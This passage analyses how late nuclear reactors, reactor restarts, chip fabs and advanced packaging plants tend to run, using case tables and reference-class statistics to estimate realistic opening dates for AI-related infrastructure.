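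The average nuclear cost overrun that Boston University found, $1.56 billion, is a poor guide to new plants. Together with an average overrun of 102.5%, it suggests a typical budget of roughly $1.5 billion, which would not pay for a large Western reactor today. Total spending across all 662 projects exceeded total budgets by 67%, according to figures in Power Magazine, while the average project overran by 40.6%. Projects with larger budgets must therefore have had larger percentage overruns on average.

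Reactor delays have grown over time, which is the most useful finding for forecasting opening dates. Oxford Global Projects found longer overruns for reactors that opened in the 1980s than for earlier ones, and still longer overruns for those that opened from the 1990s onwards. Because a 65% uplift averages over all decades, it is probably too small for a reactor planned now in a country with little recent experience of building reactors.

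### Five recent plants

| Plant | Planned opening | Actual opening | Early cost estimate | Latest cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 2016 and 2017 | 2023 and 2024 | $14 billion | about $35 billion |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2009 | 2023 | about €3 billion | about €11 billion |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2012 | 2024 | €3.3 billion | €13.2 billion |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain (first of two reactors) | 2025 | 2029–2031, as forecast in 2024 | £18 billion (both) | £31–35 billion (both, 2015 prices) |
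| Barakah 1 to 4, United Arab Emirates | 2017 to 2020 | 2021 to 2024 | $20 billion | $24–32 billion |

The cost figures use different price years, and only some include financing, so they can be compared only roughly. Delays are easier to compare. Barakah's first reactor opened about four years late, the shortest delay of the five projects, and Olkiluoto was fourteen years late.

The table leaves out abandoned projects. American utilities began building four large reactors in 2013, two at Vogtle and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned both of theirs in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. A forecaster who used only finished reactors would miss half of that group.

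Olkiluoto and Flamanville also offer a test of the outside view. Both use the EPR, a design that combines features of the French N4 and the German Konvoi. Their builders expected construction to take about five years. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* reports that the four N4 reactors took between 11 and 16 years to build, and three Konvoi-era German reactors took between 6 and 11. The median of the seven is 11 years, more than twice the plan. An 11-year forecast would have been much better but still too short, because both EPRs took about 17 years.

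The same 2018 report gives the builders' forecasts for both plants, which were inaccurate even though the plants were nearly finished. Both were due in 2019. Olkiluoto, more than twelve years into construction, was then still about five years from regular operation, and Flamanville was more than six years from joining the grid.

### Why reactors run late

Builders often start construction before they have finished the design. Edward Merrow, who studied 318 large industrial projects, found that projects with thorough early planning usually kept to budget, while those still at the concept stage could overrun by 50% or more. At Olkiluoto, engineers were still completing detailed drawings years after workers poured the first concrete. When a drawing changes after the pour, builders have to alter the building or redesign what goes inside it.

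Suppliers also forget how to do nuclear work. Vogtle was the first American plant in decades to get a new licence and start operating, and its builders relied on a Louisiana factory that delivered prefabricated sections late and with defects. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction.

Poor work has to be redone, which takes longer in a nuclear plant because inspectors need proof that each part meets the standard. At Flamanville, EDF, the French state utility, had to repair faulty welds where steam pipes passed through the reactor building's walls. Welders could no longer reach them easily, so EDF used remote-controlled robots. The fault would have been cheap to fix in a workshop, but repairing it in place delayed the project by years.

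Regulation can force changes on a design that another country has already approved. EDF says British rules required 7,000 changes to the EPR at Hinkley Point, which needed 35% more steel and 25% more concrete as a result. In the United States, regulators repeatedly tightened their rules while utilities were building plants in the 1970s and 1980s, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Regulators did not cause every problem, though, and had nothing to do with the late modules at Vogtle.

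Delay raises the cost even if the builders spend nothing extra. Suppose construction costs $10 billion, spread evenly, and lenders charge 7% a year. Interest adds about $1.9 billion if the work takes five years and about $4.3 billion if it takes ten. Many published estimates are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. EDF's €13.2 billion figure for Flamanville excludes it, while France's audit court arrived at €23.7 billion with financing included and in more recent prices.

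### What repetition improves

South Korea has the best-documented success. According to the 2018 report, Korean companies consistently built their standard 1 GW reactor in five to six years, mostly on time and on budget, because the same firms built nearly identical plants one after another. China also builds its established designs in five to six years.

Experience carries over badly to an unfamiliar design. Shin Kori 3, the first of Korea's larger APR1400 reactors, took eight years. China's first AP1000, the American design used at Vogtle, took more than nine years, only about a year less than Vogtle 3. France's N4 reactors were also slow to build, even though they came at the end of its national programme, when its industry had more experience than ever. China finished its first Hualong One in under six years, but that design drew heavily on reactors that the same companies had already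 built.

Barakah is an example of repeated construction on a single site. According to the 2018 report, its fourth reactor was costing 20–25% less than the first. That figure dates from 2017, seven years before the fourth reactor opened, so it was partly a forecast. Construction did not get faster, as the first reactor took 8.7 years and the fourth took 9.1. The owner had chosen to open one reactor a year, so faster work on the later ones might not have brought their opening dates forward. Vogtle's two reactors each took about 10.4 years from first concrete.

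A government that orders four reactors can reasonably expect the fourth to be cheaper than the first, but it shouldn't assume the fourth will be quicker to build. Savings on the later reactors also won't help the first one open on time.

### Restarts

The easiest nuclear projects for AI use existing reactors, so new-build statistics don't apply to them. France offers data centres electricity from its working fleet, so when they get power depends on the grid connection rather than on reactor construction. In one week in autumn 2026, the American operator Constellation signed 20-year contracts with Google and Amazon that support almost 1.1 GW of expansions at its existing plants (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*).

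A restart is harder, because the owner must repair a closed plant, rehire staff and regain permission to run it. Palisades in Michigan, an 805 MW reactor that shut in May 2022, has got furthest. It is the best available precedent, although its electricity will go mainly to rural cooperatives rather than a data centre. In September 2024 its owner, Holtec, told Utility Dive that the reactor was on track to restart in October 2025.

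Palisades missed that date by more than a year. Inspectors found more corrosion than expected in the steam generator tubes, which Holtec then had to repair. Workers started loading fuel in August 2026 but had to stop when a fuel assembly tilted over inside the reactor, and engineers built a special machine to retrieve it. At the end of October, the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, predicted a restart by the end of the year and hoped for one by the end of November (Arney, 2026, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*).

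World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that the reactor was fully fuelled but still cold on November 30. Holtec still had to finish some work, test the safety systems, heat the plant, start a chain reaction and connect the generator. All of that would have to go well for a restart in December. In September 2024 Holtec had expected the remaining work to take 13 months. It had now taken 26 and was still unfinished, an overrun of at least 100%.

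Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the Crane plant in Pennsylvania for 20 years. Crane is the former Three Mile Island 1, which closed in 2019 and is not the reactor that had the accident. Constellation first promised to restart it in 2028 and later brought the date forward to 2027. In September 2026 it said work was still ahead of schedule, although its licence requests awaited approval, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

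Crane's larger risk may be the transmission lines outside the plant. The regional grid operator agreed to reconnect it from 2027 but warned that the lines needed to carry its full output might not be ready until after 2030. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that Constellation plans to address this by transferring 760 MW of grid rights from an old fossil-fuel plant near Philadelphia, enough to cover 91% of Crane's 835 MW. Federal regulators allowed the transfer in June, but said only that it could "potentially" let Crane run at full output before the end of 2030. Crane is therefore less likely to deliver 835 MW in 2027 than to restart that year.

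Two cases make a very small reference class. An older case gives some reason for optimism. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, reopened Browns Ferry 1 in 2007 after 22 idle years, roughly on schedule. But that reactor had kept its operating licence, and the utility already ran two others beside it. Google also has an agreement for the restart of Duane Arnold in Iowa, which the owner plans for early 2029.

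### New large reactors

Some developers, but few technology companies, have planned data centres around new large reactors. In 2025 Fermi America, which had never built a power plant, announced plans for four AP1000 reactors to power a computing campus near Amarillo, Texas, with the first due to run in 2032.

The AP1000 design is finished, and American crews have built two at Vogtle, so the next one should avoid some of Vogtle's problems. But Vogtle's workforce has dispersed since 2024, and a new owner at a new site has to assemble another. If builders poured the first concrete in 2028, the reactor would open in 2038 at Vogtle 3's pace, or in early 2037 at Barakah's. To open it in 2032, they would have to finish in about four years, faster than China and Korea usually manage with designs they have built many times.

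### Small modular reactors

Most of the new reactors promised to technology companies are small modular reactors, which their designers hope to assemble largely from factory-made parts. These produce up to about 300 MW each, though developers also use the label for slightly larger designs. No small modular reactor was in commercial use in the United States by August 2026 (Castilho 2026, *Trying to Get Away From Gas Turbines, Data Centers Place Their Hopes*).

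The case for modular reactors follows from Flyvbjerg's explanation of overruns. If projects go wrong because they are large, slow and bespoke, a reactor built from repeated factory units should do better. Factory crews repeat the same tasks in controlled conditions, and they can work while others prepare the site. The 2018 report reviews estimates of the savings and finds 15–20% of the capital cost plausible.

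The evidence for those savings is old and often rests on opinion. One recent estimate of 15–42% assumed that factories could make any number of modules on time, and left out the cost of setting up the supply chain. The report's most concrete example was a plan to use modular work to cut a nuclear submarine's construction time from 84 months to 60. In 2024 the US Navy estimated that newer submarines of that class were running about three years late.

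Vogtle's AP1000s were modular too, and a factory that is late with its modules can hold up the whole site. Small size alone doesn't seem to help either. In Sovacool's 2014 data, reactors were prone to overruns regardless of size, according to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*. The newer Boston University study found much higher risks above 1,561 MW among energy projects of all kinds, a result that Hurley (2025), in *Investment Risk for Energy Infrastructure Construction Is Highest for Nuclear Power Plants*, links to the promise of smaller, modular renewable projects. But most single reactors are already below that threshold.

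Few small reactors have been completed, and the early ones were slow to build. Russia's floating plant, with two 35 MW reactors, took 13 years instead of the planned three or so. China's HTR-PM, a 210 MW plant with two gas-cooled reactors, took 11 years instead of about five. Both were first-of-a-kind projects, so they are a fair comparison for the first units that American companies now promise, but they don't show how long a tenth copy would take.

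Oxford Global Projects, however, found that first-of-a-kind reactors in its data had significantly smaller delays than later ones. It had only five first-of-a-kind cases, which it called too few for a reliable forecast.

Savings from repetition also need many orders. If the cost of a reactor fell by 10% each time the total number built doubled, the twelfth would cost about 31% less than the first, and it would take nearly 100 reactors to halve the cost. At 20% per doubling, it would take nine. Nobody knows which rate is right for small reactors, because no one has built a long series of them. At either rate, the first buyer would have to pay the full price, and may reasonably decide not to order.

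A group of small public utilities in Utah planned to buy six 77 MW reactors from the American company NuScale, with the first due in 2029. By January 2023, the estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the target price of electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even with generous subsidies. The plant would have cost about $20,000 per kilowatt, more than Vogtle, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same costs. Too few towns signed up, and NuScale and the utilities cancelled the project in November 2023, before construction began, so it does not appear in tables of construction overruns.

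### The technology companies' reactors

| Project | Technology company | Promised first power | Latest milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, Washington State (X-energy) | Amazon | 2030s | No permit application by November 30, 2026 |
| Kairos Power reactors | Google | 2030 | Work began on a test reactor in 2024 |
| Oklo campus, Ohio | Meta | 2030 | Agreement announced in January 2026 |
| TerraPower, up to eight reactors | Meta | 2032 | First plant of the design under construction in Wyoming |

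These agreements commit the buyers to less than the headlines suggest. Amazon has the right to buy power from the first 320 MW at Cascade, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026), but it could decline if the power proved too expensive. nuclear-news' *Data centers powered by next-gen nuclear?* (2026), which reprints an article by two critics of nuclear power, makes the same point and adds that Google and Kairos announced no purchase terms. An option to buy doesn't pay for construction, so it should raise a forecaster's confidence much less than a funded order would.

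Reactor developers have made progress. X-energy won a reactor permit in 2026, and *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young, 2026) treats this as a hopeful sign despite high costs and trouble elsewhere. In August, Oklo achieved criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, less than a year after breaking ground on a facility in Texas. The company took this as proof that the industry could now measure progress in "months rather than years" (Vasagar, 2026, *Big tech's dream of nuclear-powered data centres fails to convince the market*). But starting a chain reaction is a much smaller task than supplying a data centre around the clock for years. Investors seem unconvinced, since Oklo and NuScale both lost more than two-thirds of their value during 2026. Technology shares also fell, so the two companies' losses are only weak evidence about when the reactors will open.

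TerraPower is further ahead than most. Its first plant, a 345 MW sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, has a federal construction permit, and the company announced the official start of construction in April 2026. But the plant's planned opening date had already moved from 2028 to 2030 and then to 2031.

In September the main contractor, Bechtel, left the project. It had been a partner since 2020 and had also completed Vogtle. *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that TerraPower will seek bids for a replacement and says the schedule is unaffected. *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026) also reports that the company is keeping its 2031 date. That seems optimistic, because a new contractor needs time to price the work and take over the design, and TerraPower has not said how much slack the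 schedule had.

### Dating a promised reactor

No published record gives reliable percentiles for all these kinds of project, so the estimates below are judgements based on the cases above. They assume that the project is finished.

| Project | Count from | Central estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart of a recently closed reactor | Owner's announced date | 1 year later | 3 years later |
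| Large reactor, repeated design and same builders | First concrete | 6 years | 9 years |
| Large reactor, country without recent experience | First concrete | 10 years | 17 years |
| First small reactor of its design | Start of construction | 8 years | 13 years |

For the first small reactor, the central estimate adds the average 65% delay to a five-year plan, and the cautious estimate matches the Russian plant. On that basis, Crane would restart in 2028 rather than 2027, and Kemmerer would open in 2034 rather than 2031. If Cascade's developers applied for a permit in early 2027, received it in 18 months and began building at once, its first reactors would open around 2036.

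The chance of cancellation should also differ. An owner who has already refuelled a reactor is unlikely to cancel, whereas a developer with no permit and no firm buyer may never start. Cascade's chance of opening at all matters more than whether it opens in 2035 or 2037.

None of the new reactors will be ready in time for a data centre due in 2029, so its developer will need gas or grid power first. If that supply is secure, a late reactor need not delay the computing. A ministry that promises "nuclear-powered AI by 2032" is therefore making two forecasts, one for the chips and one for the reactor, and the chips could be running on time even if the reactor is years late.

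## Chip fabs and advanced packaging plants

The chips for such a data centre will come from abroad unless the country also builds a fab and a packaging plant, as several national plans promise. Fabs have a much better record than reactors. Between 1990 and 2020, a new fab took an average of a little under two years from the start of construction to first production. The large fabs that governments now subsidise have done worse, and slow construction explains little of the longest delays.

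### From announcement to working chips

A fab passes through eight stages, and any of the later ones may appear in the news as its "opening".

1. Announcement. The company names a place, a budget and a year.
2. Permits. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, as much electricity as 50,000 homes, and many hazardous chemicals. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a presidential advisory council's finding that permits can take 12–18 months for larger American fabs.
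3. Ground-breaking.
4. Shell. Builders finish the structure that will hold the cleanrooms.
5. Tool installation. Engineers move in and connect the machines that process wafers. The most advanced lithography machines each fill 40 freight containers.
6. First wafers. Engineers run test wafers and adjust the process.
7. Qualified volume production. Customers test sample chips, approve them, and start taking regular deliveries.
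8. Acceptable yield. Enough of the chips on each wafer work for the fab to supply its customers at a reasonable cost.

The building shell accounts for 20–40% of a new fab's capital cost, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021, Center for Security and Emerging Technology). A company can therefore finish the shell and wait for customers before spending most of the money, so a finished shell is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks.

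Yield matters more for AI chips than for most others because AI chips are so large. The simplest model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Suppose D is 0.5 in a new fab and falls to 0.1 as engineers improve the process. The yield of a 1 cm² phone chip rises from 61% to 90%. The yield of an 8 cm² AI processor rises from 2% to 45%, so a wafer with room for 60 of them goes from one good chip to 27. In practice, designers do better by adding spare circuits and selling chips with some parts switched off. But a new fab could still make phone chips profitably long before it can make AI processors, and a ministry could truthfully say that the fab was in production the whole time.

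### How long fabs take to build

VerWey used an industry database of 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to first production was 682 days. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620, Taiwan at 654, Europe and the Middle East at 690, China at 701, the Americas at 736 and Southeast Asia at 781.

The trends over time differ more:

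| Country | 1990–2000 | 2000–2010 | 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 665 days (55 fabs) | about 730 days (43) | 918 days (22) |
| China | about 630 days (14) | 747 days (75) | 675 days (95) |
| Taiwan | 610 days (27) | 703 days (30) | 642 days (27) |

(The two approximate figures are inferred from the others and the thirty-year averages, on the assumption that nearly all fabs in the Americas were in the United States.)

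Fab size made little difference to construction time. The 54 largest fabs in VerWey's regional breakdown, each able to process at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 668 days on average, slightly less than the rest. None was in the United States.

VerWey attributes part of the slowdown to American permitting rules. That may be right, but these figures are poor evidence for it because they cover only the time after construction starts, and most permits come earlier. Something must have slowed construction itself. One possible cause is lack of practice, since American companies started fewer than half as many fabs in the 2010s as in the 1990s.

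The data also omit every fab that was unfinished in December 2020. As with AI data centres, this makes construction in the last decade look faster than it was, especially in China, where the number of projects was growing. The omission may account for part of China's apparent improvement from 747 days to 675.

For a forecaster, the count's larger gaps are the months between announcement and ground-breaking and the time needed to raise volume and yield after first production. The count also leaves out abandoned fabs and extensions to existing ones. VerWey gives average durations without the companies' original schedules, so nobody can calculate an overrun or a P80 from these averages.

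Building a fab, including permits and design, takes 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan, according to the fab builder Exyte, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. TechSpot adds a figure of 34 months for Europe and attributes Taiwan's speed mainly to experience. Taiwanese crews also work around the clock.

Exyte's totals look short compared with VerWey's data. American fabs of the 2010s averaged 30 months from the start of construction, and adding 12–18 months for permits would bring that to 42–48 months. Taiwanese fabs averaged 21 months, also excluding permitting. Exyte may be describing well-run projects rather than average ones. Its claim that building a fab takes twice as long in America as in Taiwan holds up better, provided that Taiwanese permits take very little time.

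### Promised and actual dates

The table covers nine plants that have appeared in national plans. For unfinished plants, the last column gives the date of the latest status.

| Plant | First promised production | Latest date or outcome | Delay | Status as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2024 | Volume production in late 2024 | None | Finished |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | Second half of 2027 | About 1 year | December 2026 |
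| Intel Ohio, first fab | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | 5–6 years | August 2026 |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | Second half of 2024 | 2027 | About 3 years | November 2026 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | End of 2024 | Volume production in December 2024 | None | Finished |
| TSMC Dresden, Germany | End of 2027 | End of 2027 | None announced | November 2026 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2027 | October 2027 to March 2028 | Up to 3 months | November 2025 |
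| Intel Magdeburg, Germany | 2027 | Cancelled in July 2025 | Never opened | Cancelled |
| Tata Dholera, India | First chips in December 2026 | Original date falls this month | Not yet known | Original promise |

The first target dates for Dresden, Rapidus and Dholera have not yet arrived. Of the other six projects, two had no delay, one was about one year late, one was about three years late, one was five to six years late, and the sixth was never completed. The median delay is between one and three years.

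On this record, no date has an 80% chance of being met. A seventh plant from the same population would have a 5 in 7 chance (71%) of doing no worse than Ohio, and the next-worst case has no date because Intel cancelled the plant. However, six famous plants are a poor sample, and three of them could still slip further.

TSMC's first Arizona fab only partly deserves its reputation for lateness. TSMC (2020) planned to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024. In July 2023, its chairman, Mark Liu, said there were too few skilled workers to install the equipment and delayed the opening to 2025, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. But volume production began in late 2024. The yield is comparable to that of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

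The promise was achievable because it was unambitious. Construction began in April 2021, so the fab took about 43 months to reach volume production, well over the 30-month American average to first production. The Kumamoto fab, which many people cite as a model of speed, took 32 months to reach volume production. Its opening ceremony was in February 2024, 22 months after construction began.

TSMC (2022) promised the second Arizona fab for 2026. The company later moved the date to 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026)). That was still the target on December 4, 2026, when TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab in Phoenix. The fifth fab can't yet be counted as on time or late because it has no public production date (GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth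 Arizona fab* (2026)).

News reports put the delay at Samsung's Taylor fab at about two years. In 2021, Samsung promised mass production in the second half of 2024 (*Investment in Fabrication Plant* (2021)). By November 2026 it was preparing trial runs for mid to late December, with mass production planned for 2027 and chips for its main customer, Tesla, in the second half of that year (Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026)). The two-year figure is the gap between the promised start of mass production and the trial runs. The gap between that promised start and the Tesla chips is three years.

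An Indian minister promised first chips from the Dholera fab by December 2026. One working wafer would meet that target, which was never a date for volume production. The schedule allowed 33 months from the laying of the foundation stone. VerWey's averages suggest that an experienced company could meet that schedule, but Tata, an Indian conglomerate, has never run a fab and relies on a Taiwanese partner, PSMC, for the manufacturing process.

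### From tools to volume production

Once a fab's shell is built, the date its tools arrive is probably the most useful thing to know about it. Companies usually announce this date, and it is hard to fake.

| Plant | Tools start arriving | Volume production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | October 2023 | December 2024 | 14 months |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | December 2022 | Late 2024 | About 2 years |
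| Intel Fab 62, Arizona | October 2026 | Late 2028 (planned) | About 2 years |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Last quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | 7–14 months |
| TSMC Dresden | Second half of 2027 | End of 2027 (planned) | Under 6 months |

Intel broke ground on Fab 62 in September 2021 and planned to open it in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the tool date for TSMC's second Arizona fab and says tools are expected to enter the third in September 2027.

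TSMC is building a fab in Dresden with three European chip companies, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, through a joint venture, ESMC. Builders finished the main structure in September 2026, and ESMC's president said the project was on schedule and within budget in Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026). In late November, production was still due to start at the end of 2027, according to TMTPost's *台积电德国晶圆厂预计2027年底投产*.

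According to a correction in dpa-AFX's *Richtfest für neue Dresdner ESMC-Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026), the production tools will enter the cleanrooms only in the second half of 2027. At Kumamoto's pace, volume production would then begin between September 2028 and February 2029. ESMC could still run its first wafers by the end of 2027 and fairly call that the start of production, but a carmaker waiting for chips should probably expect them about a year after the headline date.

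The second Arizona fab also has a tight schedule. It would reach volume production between December 2027 and February 2028 at Kumamoto's pace, or in late 2028 at the pace of the first Arizona fab. The faster pace seems more likely because TSMC now has trained crews at the neighboring fab and customers pressing for delivery.

### When customers cause the delay

Samsung's Taylor, Texas, fab building was 91.8% complete in March 2025, according to documents from its construction arm cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Delays Texas Fab Launch Amid Client Shortage* (2025). Samsung moved the completion date from the original April 2024 to October 2025, reportedly because too few customers wanted the plant's output. It had already postponed deliveries of lithography machines because it lacked a major customer, according to Engadget's *Samsung's Texas chip plant is reportedly delayed due to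 lack of customers*.

Then, in July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract. If Tesla's chips go into mass production in the second half of 2027, that will be 24 to 29 months later. So even a nearly finished shell in a region with other fabs can be two years from useful output when a customer signs.

Intel's Ohio site is a less clear-cut case. Intel (2022) promised production in 2025 but warned that the scope and pace would depend heavily on funding from the CHIPS Act, a US subsidy bill that Congress was still debating. The date later moved to 2027, according to ENR. In its *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025), Intel put the first fab's opening in 2030 or 2031 and the second's in 2032, saying it wanted production to start when the market needed it. Fortune (2025) also cites Intel's financial troubles and the departure of its chief executive.

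A company has good reason to blame a delay on demand, because that sounds better than running short of money. Intel's explanation has some independent support, since construction never stopped and the company kept the option of speeding up. *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (Vugrincic, 2026) reports that Intel was still adjusting the timing to customer demand in August 2026. No reported labour shortage or building fault comes close to explaining a five-year delay.

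Germany offered Intel about €10 billion for a fab in Magdeburg, but the project had hardly started when Intel postponed it by two years in September 2024. Intel cancelled it the following July. Faster permits or better builders would not have prevented the cancellation.

Forecasters should keep the two kinds of delay apart for several reasons:

- A delay caused by demand can reverse. TSMC brought its second Arizona fab forward when customers asked, but a company can seldom recover a year lost to bad construction.
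- It can affect many fabs at once. Companies announced Taylor, Ohio and Magdeburg within four months of each other, during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, and all three stalled when the shortage ended.
- Construction statistics can't predict it. VerWey's American average would have put the Ohio fab's first production in early 2025.

Companies may also misjudge demand when they postpone projects. Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity (James 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). Samsung had no major customer at Taylor, but later expected demand for its more advanced processes to exceed its capacity in 2027, according to Kwon (2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*).

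Demand for AI chips is very strong in 2026, so a fab that is nearly ready is unlikely to stall for lack of customers. But a fab announced now would open in around 2030 or later, and today's shortage is weak evidence of demand then. The governments that subsidised the Ohio and Magdeburg fabs were also responding to a shortage.

### Why some fabs open on time

Germany is useful for comparing fabs because its projects have had such different results. Infineon, a German maker of power chips, opened a new fab in Dresden ahead of schedule in July 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Infineon opens Dresden chip plant ahead of schedule, boosting global supply capacity*). The Magdeburg project, about 200 km away, had the larger subsidy. Forecasts based on national averages would have been similar for both projects.

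The type of process explains part of the difference. Infineon makes power chips, which don't need the newest lithography, and it had made them in Dresden for years. The Kumamoto fab uses processes that TSMC had run in Taiwan for most of a decade. Even the first Arizona fab copied a process already working in Taiwan. At Taylor, by contrast, Samsung is trying to stabilise the yield of its 2-nanometre process, one of the newest in the industry, while it starts up the plant. Liang argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (2026) that yield and stable output at Taylor will decide whether Samsung can turn large orders into a wider recovery.

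Rapidus is a new operator using a new process. Japanese companies founded it in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips with technology from IBM, and it had never sold a chip. It has kept to its schedule so far, breaking ground in September 2023, starting a pilot line in April 2025 and making working prototype transistors that July. But working transistors come long before good yield on large chips, which Samsung has struggled to achieve despite having much more experience. Rapidus might well start production by March 2028 and still need another year or two before it can supply AI processors in quantity.

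A committed customer may matter most. Sony and Denso own part of the Kumamoto fab and buy its chips, and Dresden's three European shareholders are its intended customers. Infineon fills its fab with its own products. Samsung and Intel, by contrast, started building hoping to attract outside customers later. An ownership stake also gives the customer a reason to stay if the fab is late, a reason Microsoft lacked at Loughton.

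A shortage of skilled local labour seems to have delayed fabs by months rather than years. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* says the United States had not built large fabs for more than 20 years, so few builders had the necessary skills. TSMC considered flying in engineers from Taiwan (Gordon, 2023). Intel had run American fabs for decades, so inexperience should have affected it less, yet its delay is the longest in the table.

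The timing of subsidies is harder to judge. Japan approved up to ¥476 billion for Kumamoto in June 2022, two months after construction began. American companies waited much longer, and Intel's final agreement came only in November 2024. The wait may have slowed Ohio at first. But Intel announced its longest postponement three months after it signed, so by then money from Washington was not enough to keep the project on schedule. (American payments also depend on milestones, so a company that slows down receives its money later.)

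These advantages tend to occur together. Kumamoto had an old process, an experienced operator, customers as shareholders, skilled local builders and an early subsidy, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered. Nine plants are far too few to separate the effects of five causes. Still, the table has no successful precedent for a national plan with a new operator, a new process and no named customer. Rapidus is the only current attempt at such a plan.

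### What advanced packaging does

The chips on a finished wafer must be packaged before they can serve as AI accelerators. The most widely used form of advanced packaging, which TSMC calls CoWoS, places processors and stacks of memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a larger base that connects it to the circuit board. The short, dense wiring lets the processor read its memory much faster than it could across an ordinary board.

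Errors are expensive at this stage because one bad joint can waste every good chip in the package. A Blackwell accelerator has two processors and eight memory stacks. If each of the ten attachments works 99% of the time, about 90% of the packages work. At 95%, only about 60% do. A packaging plant therefore needs time after it opens to raise its yield, in addition to the time the fab needs.

Chipmakers still ship chips made in one country to another for packaging because that is where the capacity is. TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, close to its fabs, its engineers and the makers of specialised materials. Shipping is a minor obstacle because the chips are light and extremely valuable. A packaging plant also needs memory, which comes mainly from South Korea, so a country that builds a plant gains only part of the supply chain.

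A country can therefore produce wafers long before it produces accelerators. For TSMC's Arizona chips, the gap will last at least three years, from late 2024 to 2028.

### Packaging plants and their dates

Amkor announced its Arizona plant in November 2023 and expected to be ready for production in two to three years. It then changed sites, raised the planned investment from $2 billion to $7 billion and broke ground in October 2025. Production is now due in early 2028, about 50 months after the announcement. That is 39% longer than the three-year estimate and 108% longer than the two-year one, though part of the delay is because the plant will be much larger than first planned.

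TSMC added two Arizona packaging plants to its plans in March 2025. By April 2026, thirteen months later, it had begun early construction on the first, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

SK hynix, the South Korean company that supplies much of the memory for AI accelerators, announced a $3.9 billion packaging plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, in April 2024. It plans to start stacking memory chips there in the second half of 2028. Residents objected to the site, and the city council didn't approve the rezoning until May 2025. But the plan allowed 51 to 56 months from announcement to production, so it had more room than Amkor's for a year spent on local approval.

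The most useful finished example is Micron's plant in Sanand, India, which assembles and tests memory chips. This is simpler than advanced packaging, which would have required more learning. The American memory company announced the plant in June 2023, with the first phase due to start operating in late 2024. It opened in February 2026, after 32 months instead of about 18. That is an overrun of nearly 80%, even though Micron had decades of experience and the Indian government was paying half the project's cost.

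Projects can also be cancelled. When Intel dropped its planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, it also dropped a plant in Wrocław, Poland, that would have assembled and tested the fab's chips.

### Dating a packaging plant with borrowed records

Suppose a government announces in January 2027 that an experienced company will open an advanced packaging plant by January 2030, 36 months later. Among the closest precedents, Sanand took 32 months from announcement, while Amkor and SK hynix plan to take about 50 and 54 months.

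Percentage overruns would be a poor guide here. If SK hynix overran by the same percentage as Micron, its plant would take about eight years, which seems far too pessimistic given its already generous schedule. The projects' durations vary much less than their percentage overruns, and suggest a central estimate of around 50 months, or March 2031, more than a year after the promised date.

If three past cases and a fourth come from the same population, the fourth has a 50% chance of falling between the shortest and longest of the three. For *n* past cases the chance is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so it would take nine to reach 80%. A range of 32 to 54 months, from September 2029 to July 2031, would therefore be wrong about half the time, even if Amkor and SK hynix both kept to their current dates.

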